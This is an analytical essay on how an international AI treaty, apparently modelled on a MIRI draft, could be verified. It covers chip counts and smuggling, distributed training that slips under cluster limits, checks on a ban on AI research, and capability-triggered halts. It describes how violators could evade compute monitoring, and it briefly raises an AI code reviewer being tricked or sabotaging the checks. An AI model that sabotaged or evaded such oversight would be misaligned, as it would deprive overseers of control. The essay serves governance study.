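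That million is a rough judgement, and bookkeeping errors can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a double count of Oracle's Nvidia chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified buildings holding only 15 per cent of the stock, though it looked only for large ones.

A million H100s would make up 62,500 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit of 16. Used in a single programme, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in under 20 minutes at peak speed. Baker and colleagues want to catch uses of roughly 2,000 chips. Inspectors would need a count accurate to one chip in 10,000 to be sure that no more than 2,000 were missing from a stock of 20 million. That is 500 times more precise than a count that leaves a million unaccounted for. Treaty inspectors should do much better than outside researchers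 because they would have serial numbers and the right to enter buildings, but nobody has tried such a count.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling under American export controls gives some idea of how many chips can leave a legal supply chain unnoticed. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

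Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first began with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for possibly false allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000 respectively. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the detection rate and the sales per dealer are both educated guesses.

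An earlier estimate had an even wider range. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. They also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

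Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from inspectors, because selling them is legal inside China and Beijing could declare them under a treaty. The smuggling estimates still show how uncertain a count remains after years of investigation by journalists and prosecutors. Epoch AI's interval alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide.

Customs records can also help inspectors find diverted chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The largest American smuggling indictment involved $2.5 billion of servers containing about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through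 one of them, so inspectors can use a gap to decide where to look but not to determine how many chips are missing.

Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but of far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to China and Hong Kong. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the records.

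### China's own production

Inspectors would also need to know how many chips China makes. Foreign analysts currently infer this from the supply of parts. Epoch AI added up the memory available to Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, because memory limits production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. About 510,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in.

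Estimates from the Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, are lower, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. The B300 is a later Nvidia chip with about 3.4 times the H100's rated computing power. The low end is a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

Analysts also differ in whether they count dies or chips. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei aimed for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and current Ascend chips contain two, so that target would yield about 800,000 chips.

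Hidden chip parts may be a bigger problem for inspectors than hidden factories. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had evaded export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, The Decoder reported. An inspector who counted only finished chips would have missed these dies, which were enough to make more than a million chips.

SemiAnalysis expects SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's Ascend chips need no more than 20,000 of them. Because SMIC would have so much spare capacity, inspectors would learn more by monitoring high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than processors. But half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that Chinese companies already produce in quantity, so counting HBM would miss them.

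### Satellites, electricity and intelligence

If reconciliation shows that chips are missing, inspectors have to find the building that houses them. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must shed that much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site this size usually needs cooling towers or large chiller plants on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This looks unusual from above, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

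In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The sample had only four sites below that size, so the test doesn't establish the smallest data centre that satellite images could reveal. Intelligence agencies may also have better tools than researchers with public images.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten use, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate all day. A violator could avoid the records by generating its own electricity. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion.

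Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious and don't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

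Intercepted communications may add little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building and a careful operator would disconnect the site from the internet. Seismic sensors could detect the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only if someone placed them nearby. The remaining source is informants, and smaller sites have fewer of them because they employ fewer people.

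These limits create a problem for the MIRI draft. Article V gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the draft's appendix expects authorities to register clusters of 100 by about day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. For over a year, then, a state that had missed the deadline might be cheating or might just be finding the job hard, and its rivals would struggle to tell which.

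### Training across many small sites

A violator may not need a large building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps and then send the other sites a compressed summary of what changed, instead of exchanging gradients about once a second.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Participants around the world, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, rounded to two bits each. This made each update more than 146 times smaller, reducing it from 288 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a one-gigabit connection. Compared with sending full updates at every step, total traffic fell by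 a factor of about 4,400.

*Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes a run in which 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left over 40 days while training a model with 8.6 billion weights.

The table compares these runs with two earlier ones that Lidin and colleagues use as baselines. The FLOP figures are estimates from a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token of training text.

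| Run | Weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 machines, 112 H100s in all |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least eight B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly consumer cards |

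All four training runs would have needed approval under the MIRI draft because they exceeded 10^22 FLOP. The largest used about half of the draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP, and about 0.5% of the 10^26 FLOP at which testing might begin under a capability-triggered halt.

The efficiency lost by spreading out training is hard to measure. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the work. Consilience, which used a different method, scored only 24.2 per cent on MMLU. The loss from using consumer hardware is clearer. The 40-day Pluralis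 run averaged about 7.5 × 10^15 operations per second, which 16 H100s could deliver at half their peak speed.

The MIRI draft's coverage threshold of 16 H100-equivalents works well against a single cluster, which would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten such clusters working together would need 73 days, or about five months if they wasted half their computing power, and their chips would cost about $5 million in total at 2025 prices. INTELLECT-1 already ran on machines with eight H100s each, half the threshold. A Covenant participant with eight B200s had about 20 H100-equivalents and would have exceeded the threshold, but one with six B200s would not. The draft counts chips as one cluster if their owner networks them to work together, so this scheme would be illegal, but inspectors would have no reason to visit any of the sites.

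A halt that covers only runs above 10^26 FLOP is much harder to evade by splitting training across small sites. Reaching that total within a year would take about 200 sites of 16 H100s at perfect efficiency, or 400 at 50% efficiency. Organising hundreds of sites in secret would give intelligence agencies many more chances to notice, and nobody has yet shown that distributed training works at anything near that scale.

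Pre-training is also the hardest stage to distribute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which comes with a public simulator of such evasion, focuses on pre-training for that reason and treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as easier to distribute. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is therefore easier to evade than its main limit. Ten clusters of 16 chips could reach it in about a week.

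The remedies in *The Closing Window* (2026) include a cap on the memory in unmonitored clusters, a tighter limit on their size, and help from internet providers in spotting suspicious transfers. The MIRI draft already includes a memory cap of 1,280 gigabytes. The cap should help against Covenant's method, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model. It would help less against the method in *Agora*, in which each participant holds only a slice of the model, though Pluralis has demonstrated this only with a fairly small model.

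A developer could also split a training run across chips rented from several cloud companies, keeping each part below the reporting threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that providers could detect this from how much data is sent and where it goes, but only if they shared information with one another.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It cites decentralised models of up to 10 billion weights as evidence of the trend, and Covenant-72B was already seven times that size.

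### Inspections that no state has to request

Inspectors need the right to enter suspicious sites. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection and allows up to 20 a year in each country. But its Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that states have historically avoided demanding challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. To get around this, it suggests a monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, chip exports and cloud-computing records. An unexplained anomaly in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. The proposal came out of a research event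 that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026.

Whether the idea can work depends on how the trigger is calibrated, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open. If it flagged every hidden data centre but also 1 per cent of innocent sites each year, the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would produce 3 to 13 false alarms a year worldwide, which inspectors could handle. Above 0.1 megawatts, there would be 100 to 300. If five of 20,000 sites at that scale were hidden, inspectors would make about 205 visits to find them. The true number of false alarms would be far higher, because the United States alone has millions of businesses with a similar steady demand for power, and flagging 1 per cent of just one million would mean 10,000 visits.

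Requiring two warning signs before an inspection would reduce the number of inspections. However, false alarms from satellite images and power records are not independent. A hospital with large chillers also uses a lot of electricity, so it would tend to set off both. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two sources as independent, which is true in the sense that a violator has to evade both.

An imbalance in the global count would make a poor trigger too. Epoch AI's double counting of Oracle's chips would have looked like a million missing H100-equivalents, and inspectors would have had no building to visit. A trigger tied to a particular owner would be more practical. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, took in at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI used.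 If importers had to account for gaps of this size, inspectors would have had known addresses to visit and a specific discrepancy to ask about. It could still have been a false alarm, since Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

This kind of trigger relies on sales records from outside the country under suspicion. If a state makes and installs its own chips at home, the factory records and electricity data would both come from the government under inspection, unless inspectors were already inside the factories.

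## Can a ban on AI research be checked?

Hidden chips get harder to find as training methods improve, because developers need fewer of them to train the same model. To slow that improvement, the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computation, so inspectors must also check research, which is much less tangible than chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Scher (2025) called this check one of the plan's weak points.

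### How better algorithms weaken a FLOP limit

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Researchers often express it as effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain

A treaty can fix the FLOP, but the efficiency gain grows for as long as people look for better methods.

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, but estimates of the rate vary widely. The older standard figure, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, is about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold, though its results for three separate model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson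 Ho's best guess is tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. It finds that this compute fell by 16 to 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on the method of averaging, and forecasts a fall of about 20 times for the following year. An online critic of the paper objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result, because their developers had used so much compute to make up for inefficient methods that later models seemed to need very little. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of how fast the best methods improve. But inspectors need to know how soon a dangerous capability can be reproduced with little compute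 after someone first demonstrates it, and that compute falls faster when the first model was inefficient.

Suppose the first model able to give real help with a biological weapon takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If research continues, training a similar model will eventually take less than the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until the model fits under 10^24 FLOP |
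|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, forecast | 1.5 |

The limit on unmonitored clusters weakens in the same way. If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years sixteen H100s could train in about 27 days a model that now takes them two years. To keep the training time at two years, the limit would have to drop to 0.6 of a chip.

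These rates probably overstate what would happen under a ban. They come from a period when the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, and some methods help more as runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the improvements it tested gave a combined gain of only about eightfold in very small runs of around 10^15 FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years for the whole field. The switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, accounts for 72 per cent of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ones at larger scale, which a FLOP limit would stop.

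This argument's weak point is that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 2023 figure is extrapolated from them across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more readily. Data can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep running today's models, which could supply this kind of training data for new ones.

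### Which research would be illegal

The MIRI draft sorts restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and report it to the treaty's Research Controls division. They would have to prevent prohibited research, and no party could fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply tools for it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities.

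The restrictions cover training methods that would "significantly" raise general capability or "dramatically" cut the computation it requires. Someone has to decide what those words mean before the experiment, when even the researcher doesn't know how well the method will work. The draft gives that job to the Research Controls division, where every party has a representative. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also apply the thirty-day emergency power over thresholds to the definition of restricted research, so a laboratory's legal project could become illegal overnight.

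Ordinary software engineering is hard to separate from AI research. Some of the most useful advances are faster ways to do the same mathematics. FlashAttention, for example, computes a standard part of the Transformer faster, with an identical result. A method like this can leave a run's FLOP total unchanged while letting a small cluster finish sooner, which weakens the limit on cluster size. The programmer who writes it may see it as routine optimisation.

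Safety work overlaps with capability work too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which also made chatbots far more useful. The drafters can't forbid all research that overlaps in this way, because they suggest lifting the ban only when alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a track record of several years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives another reason to protect such work. In his model of a US–China pause, verified safety research on both sides makes cooperation worth more to each country and cheating less tempting.

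The two drafts also differ on methods that improve a finished model without changing its weights. The annotated draft's definition of frontier methods includes architectures, training algorithms and data generation, but leaves out techniques such as prompting. The MIRI draft's commentary says the prohibition must also cover inference algorithms. The wider rule closes a gap, because a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems. But it also brings the ban closer to the everyday work of companies that build products on existing models.

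### How much computing research needs

A researcher can write an idea for a better algorithm in a notebook, and inspectors cannot search every notebook. The case for checking research therefore depends on the need to test such ideas on chips.

Many past advances needed little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which is half the MIRI draft's threshold for covering a cluster. About half would also have been possible with no more total computation than the training run for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. Nine of the 36 used almost no FLOP, because researchers only had to show that a faster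 procedure ran correctly on enough chips.

The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 could repeat them in about 11 hours at peak speed. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years' progress at a rate of threefold per year.

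Barnett counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly, and a team working in secret would be more careful. Among advances that used a measurable amount of FLOP, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical advance in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide from inspectors.

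Researchers also need larger runs to find out which ideas are worth using, because many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if a method's benefit changes with scale, researchers have to test it at several scales to learn how useful it is. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates these scale-dependent methods from ones that help at any scale. In its tests on small models, the second group gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3 were scale-dependent.

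A hidden team with a few dozen chips could therefore keep making improvements, perhaps worth a year or so of normal progress, but would have trouble identifying the most important ones. This is the best argument that inspectors could slow prohibited research. The argument wouldn't apply to a new approach to AI that needed little computation at any stage, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop one unnoticed.

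### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is the most detailed study of how governments could check a research ban. It leaves open what the ban would cover and lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by target: secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous knowledge. The table regroups them by the kind of evidence or control they involve. Asterisks mark five that are not verification in the usual sense, but that Scher includes because they would increase confidence.

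| Evidence or control | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| People | Whistleblowers; interviews; lie detection; auditors inside high-risk organisations; signed statements from several employees; secure workplaces; training for researchers*; public orders from leaders* |
| Documents | Search warrants; registration of research plans; review before publication; record-keeping |
| Code, data and models | AI-assisted code review; monitoring software on work devices; review of training code for new methods; review of training data; tests for unexplained gains in capability |
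| Computing | Monitoring of what models are asked and what they answer; classification of chip activity; chips that run only approved models; oversight of chip-design software; oversight of chip factories |
| Intelligence | Surveillance of known high-risk targets; searches for unknown ones; sting operations |
| Limits on spread | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research*; stopping such AI from spreading*; securing algorithms and data* |

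Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best way to find secret projects. A whistleblower programme must offer informants a confidential channel to the treaty body, protection from reprisal, and a reason to come forward. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. It offers no money, because a government might regard payment as a bribe to betray the country.

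Checking by interview depends on few people having the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors would start with people who had worked on topics that are now illegal, ask what they do now, and compare the answers with employment records. A well-known researcher's unexplained departure from the field would be a lead. The workload looks manageable, since 23 teams could interview 10,000 people once a year if each team held two interviews a day on 220 working days.

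The MIRI draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but someone employed in a secret state programme would be unlikely to confess in front of an official of that state. Scher's search warrants have a similar problem. He suggests that an international judge could approve them, but the host country would have agreed to that judge's appointment. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host can't refuse, but no member has ever used it.

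For declared organisations, such as former frontier laboratories, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all their code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings such as the presence of a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not see the rest. Inspectors would have to confirm that all code went through the check, that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer, and that the reviewer was not sabotaging the process. Full-time auditors inside the organisation could help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

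As a further check on research, anyone who wanted to train a model on a monitored cluster would submit the code, and reviewers would confirm that it used only methods already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. A secret team that discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would need a large cluster to use it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The team would have to disguise the method or train on hidden hardware. This check can't prevent the discovery, but it makes it much less useful to a violator who lacks a large secret data centre.

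Several of the other mechanisms are not ready. Those that monitor chip activity need substantial research. Nobody has shown that polygraphs screen people reliably, though Scher thinks even a weak signal might prompt further inquiry. Inspectors would need better methods to confirm what data a developer used. Chips that run only approved models would resemble the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. Tests for unexplained gains in capability can justify an investigation but can't settle it. Signed statements are easy to introduce, but Scher expects them to be useless against a competent adversary. He also says some of the 28 mechanisms might prove undesirable on closer study, but doesn't say which.

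### Would partial enforcement be enough?

A research ban could be useful even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, lost funding and social stigma would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenth of the effort would reduce the yearly gain from threefold to about 12 per cent. The model in the earlier example would then take 42 years to fit under the limit, instead of four.

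Progress would probably slow by less than that. Researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so removing most of them removes a smaller share of the results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of AI research. To use an invented figure, if a tenth of the effort still produced progress at a third of the speed, the delay would be about 13 years at the threefold rate and six at the tenfold rate. That would still be a large gain for the treaty, but it might not cover the decades the MIRI draft is supposed to last.

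### What the checks would cost researchers

A government could use the same tools to watch its critics. Scher lists political repression, the suppression of legitimate research, excessive surveillance and leaks of secrets among the risks. Whistleblower channels intrude very little, but monitoring software on researchers' devices and workplace rules against personal phones intrude a great deal, and they would affect people whose work was legal but close to what a ban prohibits.

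Academic science would have to change as well, because computer scientists often work in public code repositories, which are incompatible with review before publication. Other fields have precedents for such control. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it comes into existence, a doctrine known as "born secret". Its constitutionality is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before higher courts could rule. A later challenge to export controls on cryptography, *Bernstein v. United States*, also ended without a Supreme Court decision. The American government took a lighter measure in 2014, when it paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but a funding pause does not bind privately funded researchers.

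Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could be abused, but argue that a private company controlling a superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is both near and likely without a ban. Anyone less convinced would be accepting a certain loss of freedom to prevent one that might never happen. Narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and automated screening would reduce the loss of freedom under a ban, but would also limit how much inspectors could discover.

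Gan describes a different approach in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. Plan A would make research transparent. Openness would spare scientists some of the secrecy rules and make a private breakthrough less of an advantage. But it would also make every new efficiency gain available to everyone, including countries and groups outside the agreement.

### When AI systems do the research

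Interviews, asylum and prison sentences all depend on people doing the research. That is becoming less true, as AI companies report that their own models speed up their research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives one measure from the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding pieces of work rose from about 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8 per cent a year later.

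Scher argues that a secret project needs both experts and chips until AI becomes good enough at research, and only chips after that. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. A small legal cluster could therefore run an automated researcher, with no human researchers there who might report the project.

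The 2025 draft lets people keep using existing systems on the grounds that they did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence on their own. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor what models are working on as well as what developers are training. Companies already screen users' requests for help with things like biological weapons, and could screen for AI research too. Proving to a rival that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder. Monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. Adding more AI systems doing research also may not speed it up proportionally, since Epoch AI argues that even millions of them would be limited by how well they could divide and recombine their work.

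One of Scher's remedies is to stop developers from building such models. He suggests a treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. The score requirement amounts to a capability trigger inside a ban. It has the same weakness as any other trigger, because evaluators can't yet establish the most a model can do.

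### Leaving research legal under a triggered halt

A capability-triggered halt would leave scientists free to look for better methods, so verifying it would not require interviewing them about their work or reviewing their papers. But its testers would have to keep up with whatever the scientists discovered.

The compute threshold for testing would have to fall as training methods improved. If testers began by examining models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and efficiency rose threefold a year, they would have to include runs of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year to cover equally capable models. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, they would have to include runs of 10^24 FLOP after two years. Unrestricted research would therefore steadily remove the main advantage inspectors have under a halt, which is that very large training runs are difficult to hide.

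Progress may also speed up suddenly. Tadepalli modelled a possible software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In his model, an explosion requires AI systems both to take over more kinds of research task and to do them with less computation, with a return on research effort above 1 in each case. His central estimates of these returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out any shortage of chips for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion. The result is also very sensitive to the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

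Under a halt, this kind of acceleration could begin without breaking any rule. Chip counts and power readings would look normal, and only frequent testing would reveal that a new model was much more capable than the last. A ban that restricted research would make the same work illegal from the start, though inspectors might well miss it.

A halt could still need the research checks if it also stopped related research, as Alaga and Schuett tentatively suggest. Inspectors would then have to find out who was still working on the forbidden methods, and they would lack the employment records, code reviews and informant channels that they would have had years to build under a permanent ban.

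## How can a test show that a model has crossed a danger threshold?

A capability-triggered halt can leave research legal because the parties rely on a test to detect when the research produces something dangerous. The test has to convince a government that would rather not believe the result, either because the result would stop that government's own company or because it puts a rival's model below the threshold.

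### What a trigger has to contain

Negotiators could agree on a treaty that requires developers to stop if a model can "materially help" someone build a biological weapon. Inspectors could not apply that rule without knowing whether the person getting the help is a student or a professional virologist, how much help is material, and how to measure it.

A checkable trigger has four parts. It defines a capability, including whom the model would help and what they could already do without it. It specifies the test tasks and the conditions under which the model attempts them. It sets the score that counts as crossing the threshold. It also sets rules for who decides when scores are close or tests conflict, and whether development continues in the meantime.

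In a hypothetical trigger with all four parts, testers recruit 200 people with a basic biology degree and ask them to carry out a harmless stand-in for the dangerous laboratory work. Half may use the model, and the other half may use only the internet. The model crosses the threshold if the group with the model succeeds at least twice as often as the other group. If the ratio falls between 1.5 and 2, the developer stops until a second trial gives a clear result. The researcher Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests designing tests backwards in this way, starting from a result that would plainly justify a pause.

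A trial like this would be slow and would cover only one route to one kind of harm. A precise trigger is also easier for developers to prepare for and goes out of date sooner. Companies have mostly avoided these problems by leaving at least one of the four parts unspecified.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic risk in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

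OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

A model meets the capability part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, describes the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague and the Critical one as extremely high.

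OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above one only suggests that the model has crossed the danger threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, then makes what OpenAI's framework calls a "holistic judgment". The group can find that the model has crossed the danger threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more tests. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process. An outsider can therefore read the definition of the danger threshold, and often the scores, but can't reproduce the decision.

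The framework had its first real trial in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Because of that doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Acting on doubt is a usable and cautious rule for borderline results, although OpenAI adopted it voluntarily. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company released it on 3 September with added safeguards.

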